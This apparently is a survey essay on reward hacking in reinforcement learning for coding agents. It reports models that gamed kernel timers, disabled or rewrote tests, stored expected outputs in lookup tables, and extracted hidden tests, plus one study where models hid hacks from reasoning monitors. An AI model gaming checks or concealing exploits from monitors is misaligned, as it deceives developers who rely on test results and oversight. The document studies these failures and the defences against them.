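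The monitor probably didn't cause this concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still left them out. But the monitor flagged almost nothing while the behaviour it was meant to prevent continued. MONA stopped the behaviour in this experiment, except when the approval was based on how well a frozen copy of the model finished the task. In that case, the model learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its rewrites.

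### Faster programs that do no work

Developers have documented exploitation most thoroughly in training models to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. A kernel earns reward for matching the output of a reference program, usually written with the PyTorch library, and for running faster than that program. Models can therefore exploit errors in the timing as well as flaws in the output check.

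*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on KernelBench, a public set of 250 kernel tasks. In the first version, 82 of the 250 programs moved work to where the timer didn't measure it. The apparent 18-fold overall speedup was entirely artificial. Other programs reduced the size of the problem or reused stored results. The stored results should have failed the correctness check, but a few fell within its tolerance.

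Li, Wang and colleagues changed the timer so that it waits for all the program's work to finish. After GitHub users noticed programs that postponed the calculation, the team also added checks that the output exists before the timer stops. When a reward suddenly jumps, a second model examines the program alongside the three most similar cases from a growing database of known hacks. The team also capped normalized rewards so that one unusually large result couldn't dominate an update.

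With these repairs, the reported average speedup was 3.12-fold and the median 1.42-fold. Because outsiders found one of the exploits, these figures warrant some caution, especially the average, which a few large speedups can raise.

After the early models for *Kevin* fell back on the reference program, its developers switched to a stronger starting model, QwQ-32B, which wrote enough working kernels to earn reward without it. But on tasks that called for combining several operations into one kernel, QwQ-32B combined only the simple ones and left the computationally heavy one in PyTorch. The developers then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made operations.

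Rules meant to prevent reward hacking can check for the wrong thing. AutoTriton, an earlier system, rewarded code only if it contained the marker that declares a kernel in the Triton language. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) found that about 10% of the programs AutoTriton's released model wrote for the simplest KernelBench tasks were still hacks, including some that declared a kernel but never used it. The check used in *Dr. Kernel* records which kernels run and rejects a program if none do.

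With this check in place, the share of kernels at least as fast as the reference kept rising during training, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. The policy had learned to write a correct kernel for a trivial part of the task and leave the rest alone. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimization, and their reward formula suggests why it pays:

$$R = C + C \cdot \min\!\left(\frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}},\, 3\right)$$

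C is 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise, and the T terms are running times. A correct kernel that saves no time earns 2. An attempt at a kernel that runs 1.5 times as fast earns 2.5 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, so such attempts have to work at least 80% of the time to average 2 or more. No check for hacks will flag the kernel that saves no time, since it is correct and does run.

The researchers responded by changing the reward to favour work on the operations that take the most time. With repeated rounds of refinement after training, 31.6% of their 14-billion-parameter model's kernels on the middle level of KernelBench were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference. GPT-5 achieved 28.6%, and AutoTriton 9.2%.

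Large models also exploit test rewards. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack that appeared when developers trained GPT-5 to write GPU kernels, including kernels whose output the program ignores and optimized code that never runs. *TritonRL* (2025) calls reward hacking a common issue in work on kernel generation and uses several layers of checks against it.

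### How a policy comes to use a shortcut

Training can reinforce a shortcut only if the policy sometimes tries it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined where the first attempt comes from. The model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle by reaching a target number using a given set of numbers. It can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test. The model is rewarded if the test passes, and the researchers separately check whether its answer solves the original puzzle.

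Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though the opportunity to cheat was always there. In a later experiment, the researchers trained the resistant models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before applying reinforcement learning. They kept only solutions that passed the test, as is common practice, but about 1.2% of these were cheats.

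After training on the imitation data, two of the models cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts at the peak of reinforcement learning, while honest performance stalled or fell. The data also seems to have influenced how they cheated. One of these models almost always disabled the test, whereas a model that had learned to cheat without imitation changed the puzzle into one it could solve. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters hardly cheated under either condition, so the same data doesn't affect every model equally.

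Training a coding agent to imitate rollouts that pass tests is a standard way to prepare it for reinforcement learning. If Khalifa and colleagues' result applies more widely, a weak test suite can cause damage before reinforcement learning begins, because it lets hacked rollouts into the imitation data.

Models can also learn about shortcuts from text. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models for 500 steps on hard contest problems, using a test program with three known weaknesses. They used a stricter program only to check the results. When the instructions described the weaknesses, the pass rate on the weak tests rose in all four models, while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Telling the models not to exploit the weaknesses delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it.

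In a second experiment, the models learned about the test program from documents during earlier training, and their instructions didn't mention cheating. All four still learned to exploit it. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 hid or disguised nearly all of these hacks in their written reasoning, and the two Qwen models hid or disguised about 30%. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would therefore miss many hacks that are visible in the code. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge, the experiments don't show how often a model would discover such weaknesses on its own.

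The hacks also spread to models that hadn't gone through this training. After seeing ten submissions from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 produced hacks in 84.9% of its own programs, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%. Fewer hacks got through when an agent reviewed the code, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

Training a model to have good values may not prevent reward hacking either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to have good values, then used reinforcement learning in coding environments that it could exploit. They tested the model on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. The earlier values training did not prevent reward hacking.

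It is less clear whether learning to cheat on tests makes a model misbehave in other ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, investigated this in 2026 and released their models and data. They measured low rates of wider misbehaviour, with fairly wide margins of error. They acknowledge that this makes it hard to judge inoculation prompting, a proposed remedy in which the training instructions openly permit the shortcut so that the model doesn't learn to associate it with wrongdoing.

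### Are these just bugs in the environment?

Defenders of test rewards can reply that every one of these shortcuts depended on a fault developers could fix. For example, a timer that waits for all work to finish closes the timing loophole for every later attempt. Learned judges also have exploitable faults, as the Qwen Team found with its web-page models.

*Kevin* offers some further support for this view, arguing that hacking typically appears when a task is too hard for the model. Hu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their models could solve almost none of the problems honestly. If the explanation is right, a stronger policy should have less need to cheat on a given set of tasks.

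However, developers usually give a stronger policy harder tasks, where honest success is rare again. The stronger starting model for *Kevin* also found a new shortcut. According to Li, Wang and colleagues, developers can't anticipate such exploits and discover them only during training. This supports the Qwen Team's view that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves.

There is good evidence that policies keep finding new shortcuts, but weaker evidence that growing ability is the cause. A longer training run gives a policy more time to find exploits as well as more skill. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train policies of different strengths in the same environment for the same number of attempts and count the new exploits each one finds.

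Repairs probably work better when the agent has access to less. A kernel is a single program with a fixed set of inputs and a timer, so a few dozen fixes might cover most of what can go wrong. An agent with a command line, a large repository and internet access has far more options. Some of these, such as reading documentation online, are legitimate in one task and cheating in another. Testing the final code can't reveal the difference, so the Qwen Team needed a monitor whose patterns depend on a language model's judgement.

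Repairs also depend on someone noticing the problem. Khalifa and colleagues could check every answer exactly, Hu and colleagues had a stricter test program, and Farquhar and colleagues had held-out tests. A developer without an independent check sees only the pass rate. In the Qwen Team's experiment, the model that relied on shortcuts had the higher pass rate.

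## How well tests measure success as tasks grow longer

A few dozen tests can cover most of what a contest program has to do. A compiler or a database does far more, so its tests leave more unchecked. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading test results become as programs get bigger.

### Features that pass alone and fail together

In one study, coding agents had to build 30 programs from scratch. The smallest was a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest was an operating system kernel, with about 110,000. For each program, the agent received a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests that each checked a single feature. A held-out set of tests checked the same features in combination. The specification required these combinations, and the reference solution passed both sets.

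If s_visible and s_held-out are the shares of each set that a program passes, the gap is

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

In the database task, the visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately. A held-out test might combine all three in one query that joins employees to their departments, groups them by department and keeps only certain groups. One agent wrote separate code for each operation, and its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from the join. The program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. The task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points.

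Agents came close to passing every visible test on most tasks, but the gap grew with the size of the program. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (the paper's abstract gives 28), or about 50 points from the smallest program to the largest. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide easily into parts.

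The number of visible tests didn't grow with the programs. Tasks under 10,000 lines had 53 on average and tasks over 25,000 lines had 54, although the larger tasks' reference solutions were about nine times as long. The trend therefore shows what happens when a program grows and its test suite doesn't. Writing more tests for bigger programs might narrow the gap, though the number of feature pairs would still grow faster than the number of tests.

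The gap between visible and held-out scores was smaller for stronger models, but even the strongest had one. Strong and weak models scored nearly the same on the visible tests and differed mainly on the held-out ones. A reward based on the visible tests would therefore barely distinguish sound programs from fragile ones, and training on it would do little to move a policy toward sound ones.

### Hacking or ordinary error?

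Zhao and colleagues call Δ the reward hacking gap and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. Some runs fit that description. When OpenAI's Codex agent had to write a C compiler, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that just looked up the answers. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

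But deliberate exploits like this were rare. Far more failures resembled the database, where each feature worked but the parts didn't share information, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent isn't deliberately hacking. An honest programmer would also score lower on the held-out tests, because they are harder. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, and its faults are independent. It passes about 95% of single-feature tests but only 0.95⁴, or 81%, of tests that combine four features, which is a 14-point gap without any gaming.

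A compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision supports this reading. Its developers used a public collection of more than 900 C programs, not SpecBench's tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests but only 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures were on invalid programs that it should have refused to compile, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The public collection checks only that valid programs run correctly, so it gave no feedback on rejecting invalid ones. The 83.3% may also overstate how well the compiler works, because about half of the held-out tests came from the same public collection, which the compiler already passed in full.

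Training reinforces a passing program whether its faults come from cheating or from an honest mistake, but the remedies differ. A behaviour monitor like the Qwen Team's could detect an agent storing expected outputs in a table, but it would not flag the database run, whose fault only a test of combined features could expose. To measure how much of the gap comes from optimizing against the visible tests, researchers could have agents build the same programs without seeing those tests. Any remaining gap would reflect the difficulty of the held-out tests.

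### More search and more tests

Zhao and colleagues didn't train any models. Their agents revised the code over many steps using the visible test results, while a search program selected which version to develop further. This is closer to best-of-n selection than to reinforcement learning, so finding a shortcut on one task doesn't make the model more likely to use it on the next.

Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew. In the run that produced the lookup table, the search had already found a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It then chose the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

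An earlier version of the study found a similar trend on 43 kernel tasks. The agents could see how fast each kernel ran by itself, but not whether it sped up the training of a complete model, which the researchers also checked. The success rate on the visible measure was 26.4 percentage points higher than on the hidden one after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100. Some of this gap reflects honest work rather than hacking, because a kernel can be much faster without noticeably speeding up a program that spends little time on it.

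Adding visible tests that combined features had mixed results. The average gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could write the shared code when the tests required it. On the C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that extra tests help when an agent has the ability but lacks the feedback, and can make things worse when the combinations are too hard for it. However, the gap can shrink without the program improving, because harder visible tests can lower the visible score.

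### Tests that reject correct fixes

The gap that SpecBench measures comes from tests that are too lenient, but tests taken from real repositories are often too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention, and the other 5.1% had other flaws.

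For example, one task is to add support for type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. The description of another task, from SymPy, covers one fault, but the tests also check for two others that the original programmer fixed in the same change.

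The 59.4% can't be generalized to the whole benchmark because OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed. It amounts to 82 of the 138 problems audited, or about 16% of the full 500, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Selecting problems that a model often failed also makes false positives hard to find, because a model will usually appear to solve a problem whose tests accept wrong fixes.

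Overly strict tests can reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the tests require a parameter, edit_only, that the task description doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it knew of the parameter from notes on a later Django release. If developers used such tests as a training reward, they would reinforce recalling or guessing the maintainers' choices.

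OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found that 200 of these were broken, or 27.4% of all public tasks. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

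In this audit, the engineers chose tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent review did so in 4.1%. No other category showed a larger disagreement. AI reviewers may be better at noticing tests that demand too much than tests that are missing, which would be a serious weakness in a system meant to catch false positives before training.

The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If 27% to 34% of its tasks are broken, then at least 8% to 14% of all tasks are broken and still passed. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that the tests accept, and others may come from memory or a lucky guess.

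SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified and a higher reported rate of flaws. But OpenAI selected the problems differently for each audit, so the two audits don't show that longer tasks have worse tests.

### Removing mismatched tasks from training

*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team used an agent as a judge to look for the same flaws in its training data. The agent explores a task's repository, runs commands and reads the tests, then decides whether the instructions are clear enough and whether the tests check what the instructions ask for.

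The team compared these decisions with human labels using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, out of 100. On whether tests matched instructions, the judge scored 78.7 with worked examples in its prompt and 81.2 when it also saw the real fix. With both, it scored 90.8 on clarity. Deciding whether tests match a request is harder than judging clarity because the judge has to work out what the tests cover as well as what the request means.

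Tasks that one of the team's models never solved were much more likely to be low-quality than tasks it solved often. Developers who keep unsolved tasks because they look challenging may therefore be collecting broken ones. A broken task does the most harm when a few attempts happen to match its hidden requirements, because training then reinforces those attempts over equally good attempts that don't.

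After the team removed mismatched and unclear tasks, reinforcement learning produced better results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and about the same result on SWE-bench Verified. The team shows the gains only as training curves. The gain on SWE-bench Pro is also hard to interpret because OpenAI judged many of that benchmark's tasks broken.

Filtering makes a test-based reward more reliable partly by narrowing the range of tasks. It keeps a task only if the instructions are clear and the tests match them. "Let customers export their data" would probably be too vague to keep, so a policy trained on the filtered tasks would get less practice with vague requests.

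### What maintainers reject

Code can also pass a good set of tests and still need more work before anyone would use it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this in two studies. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source repositories that had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the maintainers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of attempts.

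METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes and judged none ready to merge. Only four had passed the tests, so the study provides little evidence about passing code in general. All four lacked adequate new tests, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't correctly implement the main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each one, or about a third of the time the original work took.

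In the later study, by METR (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the models' adjusted rates were 24 percentage points lower than their test pass rates, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

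The maintainers rejected some changes because they failed to fix the issue or broke other code. These changes were false positives that better tests could catch. The maintainers rejected others for code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. A test suite can reject a few kinds of bad style, but it can't measure whether a maintainer will find the code easy to work with.

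METR doesn't claim that models are incapable of passing such a review. The agents got only one attempt and no feedback, and better instructions might have prevented many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks.

The human-written fixes for these issues changed only about 17 lines on average, so tests can miss much of what maintainers want even on small tasks.

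METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid fix for only one issue. This result looks much more favourable to the tests than OpenAI's audit, but one in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. The two reviews also used different standards. A fix that works but is poorly written counts as wrongly rejected when judged on whether it works, but not on whether a maintainer would merge it.

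### Tasks that take hours or weeks

On long tasks, the definition of success can determine the result. METR summarizes a model's ability with a 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains as the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

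| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counted as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. The largest is at least 24 times the smallest, even though all three come from the same attempts. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. Long tasks were already scarce, with only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite taking 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

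A developer who trains on test results has to make the same decision about cheating, and would get the most generous version by default.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) aimed to build checks that stay reliable on much longer tasks. Each of its 20 tasks would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, and agents get two to ten hours. One task is to rewrite the Kubernetes server-management system in another language, checked by about 3,600 tests. Another is to build a tool that analyses Java code, checked by 68,186 comparisons with an existing tool. Others require building a working copy of a product such as Slack.

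Most tasks have visible tests for feedback and stricter hidden ones for the final score. Depending on the task, the hidden checks also measure speed, repeat the work on unseen data or look for forbidden shortcuts. In the four tasks that involve copying a product, an AI agent also uses the finished application and judges its interface, and the final score is the lower of this agent's score and the test score. Before accepting a task, the researchers had another agent try to cheat on it.

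None of the 13 combinations of model and agent software solved more than 30% of the tasks. An LLM judge reviewed all 1,300 rollouts and found that 13.8% included an attempted shortcut. In 132 rollouts, or 10.2%, the submitted work contained a clear attempt to bypass the checks, and none of these earned a reward. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate of such submissions, at 26%, while Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 0.5% and one model had none.

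This is good evidence that careful checks can stop many exploits on long tasks, but it doesn't show that they stop all of them. The review relied on visible traces in the rollouts and on alarms from the checks, so an exploit that got past the checks was also more likely to get past the review. Desai and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. The agents also didn't train against these checks, so they had no chance to learn from thousands of failed exploits.

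The benchmark would be hard to use for training because it requires so much compute and human work. A rollout used 27.2 million tokens on average, mostly from feeding earlier context back into the model, so a group of sixteen rollouts on one task would use about 435 million. The checks relied on 11 people, who wrote the 20 tasks and a reference solution for each.

### A long task that was not open-ended

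Length alone doesn't make a task hard to check. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the Zig programming language to Rust, largely with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, according to extracts from the post on the link blog skybrian. Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would need a year to rewrite it.

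The main phase took 11 days. Sumner aimed for a mechanical translation that changed as little behaviour as possible, so the old program served as a nearly complete specification. Bun's existing tests were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could run against both versions. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, calls this a crucial factor because it let the agents check much of their own work. Sumner's confidence grew as more tests passed and he saw how closely the new code matched the old.

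The tests weren't the only check. Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents' output for bugs and changing their instructions to fix recurring problems. Rust's compiler also rejected some kinds of error before any test ran. Even though the code had passed the test suite, the team addressed findings from 11 rounds of AI security review after the merge.

Sumner reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the Rust version of Bun since June 2026 and that few people noticed a difference. Willison (2026) found evidence of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code. This supports Sumner's report that Anthropic had released it, but doesn't show that it was free of new bugs. Anthropic owns Bun and makes the model, so the account of the project's success comes from an interested party.

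The order-management firm's export feature might need only a few hundred lines of code, but its owner has no earlier version to compare it with.

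## Rewards for software work that has no test suite

If a task has no tests and no earlier version to compare against, the reward has to come from inspecting the finished work. *The Verification Horizon* describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team used language models to inspect web pages and whole repositories, and used working programmers' own reactions to judge how well their everyday requests were handled.

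### Judging a web page by using it

The Qwen Team's first judge for web pages was a language model that was given source code and screenshots. For each request, it scored a checklist of about 26 items from 0 to 10 each. More than a third of the items concerned function, and the rest covered matters such as content, layout and visual quality.

The team compared this judge with human annotators on 671 tasks, using pages made by eight models. The judge ranked the models much as the humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.91 depending on which language model did the judging. When it compared two pages directly, however, it agreed with the annotators only 34% to 41% of the time. The team doesn't explain how it counted ties, so it's unclear how bad that is. But the language model whose overall ranking was closer to the humans' agreed with them less often on pairs of pages. Pairwise agreement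 matters more for training, because reinforcement learning compares a handful of attempts at one task, while the overall ranking averages over hundreds of tasks and so hides mistakes about individual pages.

Judges that see only code and screenshots can also miss some faults. A screenshot shows that a page has an export button, but not what happens when a customer clicks it. These were also the judges that models had exploited by writing longer styling and script code.

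The replacement judge operates the page. A program first collects the page's controls and current state, and a language model turns the request into criteria. A planner then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or pressing a key. Software performs these actions in a live browser and records the screen, changes to the page and any error messages. A judge model then scores frames from the recording against the criteria. For the export feature, the planner might open the order list and click the button, and the recording would show whether anything happened.

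An agent that chose each action after seeing the result of the previous one would behave more like a human tester. The Qwen Team rejected that design because it costs more and because early mistakes would affect every later step. But a plan written in advance can't adapt. If an unexpected dialog covers the export button, the remaining clicks may miss, and the page could score lower because of a fault in the plan.

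The choice of actions affects the score. When the team also gave the planner the evaluation checklist, two models' average Elo ratings rose by about 15 points each, although the models' pages hadn't improved. Elo ratings, also used in chess, rank competitors by their results against each other.

In reinforcement learning, the interactive judge led to higher test scores than two judges that relied on code and screenshots, and page length stayed stable. The team reports these results only as training curves. It attributes the stability to rewarding the page's behavior rather than its source code. However, the interactive judge also reads the source code, so longer code could still influence it. The curves show only that the policy didn't learn to exploit this during the run.

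The team's numerical result comes from a simpler use of the judge. An intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus made four pages for each request, the judge picked the best, and the model trained on the chosen pages. Its score on the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Its Elo rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545, which implies that it would win about 55% of contests against the earlier version. The human result is stronger evidence, because the benchmark apparently uses the interactive judge for scoring, and repeated judging of the same recordings moved ratings by as much as 26 points. The experiment had no comparison model trained on randomly chosen pages, so some of the six-point gain in the human evaluation may come from the extra training rather than the judge's choices.

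### An evaluator that writes its own tests

The Qwen Team built an evaluator agent that checks a finished repository against its specification. The agent breaks the specification into a checklist and examines the code against each item, writing and running tests as it goes. It reports the share of items that pass and an overall score that gives more weight to more important items.

To see how good these scores were, the team used NL2Repo, a benchmark of 104 tasks in which a model writes a repository from a description. Each task has a real test suite, which the team treated as approximately correct. For each task it kept up to four repositories by different models, then measured how often the evaluator gave its highest overall score to the one that did best on the tests. It also calculated Kendall's τ over pairs of repositories for the same task:

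$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 0 means the ordering is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The team revised the evaluator's instructions five times. Each of the first four revisions responded to a fault the team had observed, and the fifth tested whether more detailed rules would help further.

| Prompt | Main change | Best repository chosen | Kendall's τ |
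|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | run tests instead of only reading code | 57.9% | 0.379 |
| v2 | also check the whole program from end to end | 63.9% | 0.420 |
| v3 | don't repair the code, reuse its tests or excuse its failures | 62.4% | 0.440 |
| v4 | read only the necessary parts of the code | 67.4% | 0.473 |
| v5 | add long lists of forbidden commands and further rules | 59.6% | 0.471 |

The faults behind v3 would be especially dangerous in reinforcement learning. The evaluator sometimes fixed bugs before grading the code, ran the tests it found in the repository, or argued that a failing behaviour was acceptable. A policy could exploit the evaluator's use of existing tests by leaving easy ones in the repository, much as the model in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment learned to write easy tests for itself.

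With v4, the evaluator put about 74% of pairs in the right order, counting ties as half right. The last revision made its choices worse, and the team concludes that too many rules overwhelm the model. Some of these differences could be noise, because with only 104 tasks the sampling error on each percentage is about five points. The ranking of the prompts also depends on the measure. Under the first three prompts, the checklist pass rate correlated better with test results than the overall score did, although *The Verification Horizon* prefers the overall score on the grounds that it tracks test results better. The pass rate's correlation under v2 was 0.62, slightly above the overall score's 0.60 under v4.

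The team then gave the v4 prompt to four models. A score of 8 or more counts as acceptable quality. The last two columns show how many repositories each model scored that high and how well those repositories did on the real tests, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Evaluator model | Best repository chosen | Kendall's τ | Repositories accepted | Their average test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 0.579 | 139 | 0.615 |
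| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 0.553 | 129 | 0.595 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 0.493 | 133 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 0.420 | 118 | 0.611 |

Qwen 3.6 Plus appears to be the model from the prompt experiment, where it chose the best repository 67.4% of the time with the same instructions. If so, the same evaluator's results differed by five points between two runs, about half the total gain from v1 to v4. Qwen 3.7 Plus varied more, by about ten points either way.

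DeepSeek V4 Pro was the worst at ranking, but the repositories it accepted were as good as those accepted by the other models. Shum and colleagues found something similar with SWE-RM: competing models could select well but still give poor results when used for training. The Qwen Team concludes that the right evaluator depends on its use. A filter mainly has to reject bad work, while an evaluator for reinforcement learning has to rank the attempts at each task correctly and give them scores far enough apart to learn from.

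Even with the best evaluator, the accepted repositories had an average test score of only about 0.6. Some of the shortfall may come from tests that require details the specification leaves open, but an evaluator that mistakes half-working programs for working ones would produce the same score. The benchmark probably also overstates how well the evaluators would perform in training, because the team deliberately kept repositories with very different test scores. The attempts in a training group all come from one policy and may be hard to tell apart.

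### What filtering shows about the evaluator

The team next used the evaluator to choose training data. It wrote specifications for public GitHub repositories and had an in-house model build each project from its specification. After removing broken outputs with simple rules, the team used the same model as the evaluator to score the remaining 19,050 rollouts. It trained Qwen 3.6 Turbo on the rollouts that scored at least 8, and trained comparison models on a random sample of equal size and on the full set. Qwen 3.6 Turbo scored 11.41 on the benchmark before training. The table gives the scores after training, each averaged over three evaluation runs.

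| Training data | Rollouts | 150 steps | 300 steps | 450 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random sample | 9,139 | 20.29 | 21.22 | 21.61* | – |
| chosen by the evaluator | 9,139 | 19.58 | 22.43 | 23.52* | – |
| full set | 19,050 | 20.78 | 23.14 | 21.15 | 24.75 |

*These two runs ended at step 426.

With training sets of equal size, selecting rollouts with the evaluator produced a final score 1.91 points higher than selecting them at random. But training on randomly chosen working rollouts already accounted for about ten of the twelve points gained over the starting model. Training on the full set scored higher still, at 24.75, although it took more training steps. Filtering therefore helps most when training compute is limited. Developers who can train on twice the data may not need the evaluator.

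The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because scores swing between checkpoints by more than the difference the team wants to measure. The model trained on the full set lost two points between steps 300 and 450, then gained 3.6 points by step 600. Using one model as both builder and evaluator is another weakness, since it may miss the kinds of mistake it tends to make.

These experiments don't test whether the evaluator's scores stay reliable when a policy is repeatedly updated to raise them. The builder wrote its repositories once, the evaluator scored them once, and Qwen 3.6 Turbo learned to imitate the winning repositories. The Qwen Team leaves a training loop with a regularly updated evaluator to future work.

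### Testing a reward before using it

Evaluators can also make mistakes in the checks they write. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Huawei that tests each reward on examples before an agent works towards it. The system is built for office work with spreadsheets, documents and other tools, not for programming, but such tasks also lack ready-made tests. In one of the paper's examples, a weekly report gives a completion rate of 92% when the source rows give 78%. The report would pass a check that the file exists, and it might also pass a language model's overall assessment.

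Three language models draft the requirements without seeing any attempt at the task, then revise them after seeing several attempts. Another model merges the drafts. Each requirement becomes either a pass-or-fail test or a criterion graded on three levels, and the system attaches a repeatable check to it. For the weekly report, the check recalculates the rate from the source rows and records the verdict with its evidence, which is that the expected rate was 78% and the rate found was 92%. The record also distinguishes a real failure from a missing file or a check that crashed.

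Next, the system tests its own checks by creating correct outputs, outputs with a deliberate error, and near misses. For the order export, a correct file might include a company name containing a comma, an erroneous file might lack the last row, and a near miss might contain every order but count a cancelled one in the total. Other language models label these cases without seeing the checks. If a check returns the wrong result, the system proposes a repair.

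Let G be the recorded cases that the current reward judges in line with their labels, and F the newly found cases that it gets wrong. Let G′ be the cases that the repaired reward gets right, and U′ those it cannot decide. The system accepts a repair only if

$$G \subseteq G', \qquad F \cap G' \neq \varnothing, \qquad U' = \varnothing$$

The repair must keep every earlier correct verdict, fix at least one new mistake and leave no recorded case undecided. Test suites are easier to repair than reward models because they are better protected against side effects, and this rule gives language-model checks some of that protection, but only for recorded cases. If the labels are wrong, the rule preserves wrong verdicts as firmly as right ones, and Feng and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the labels were.

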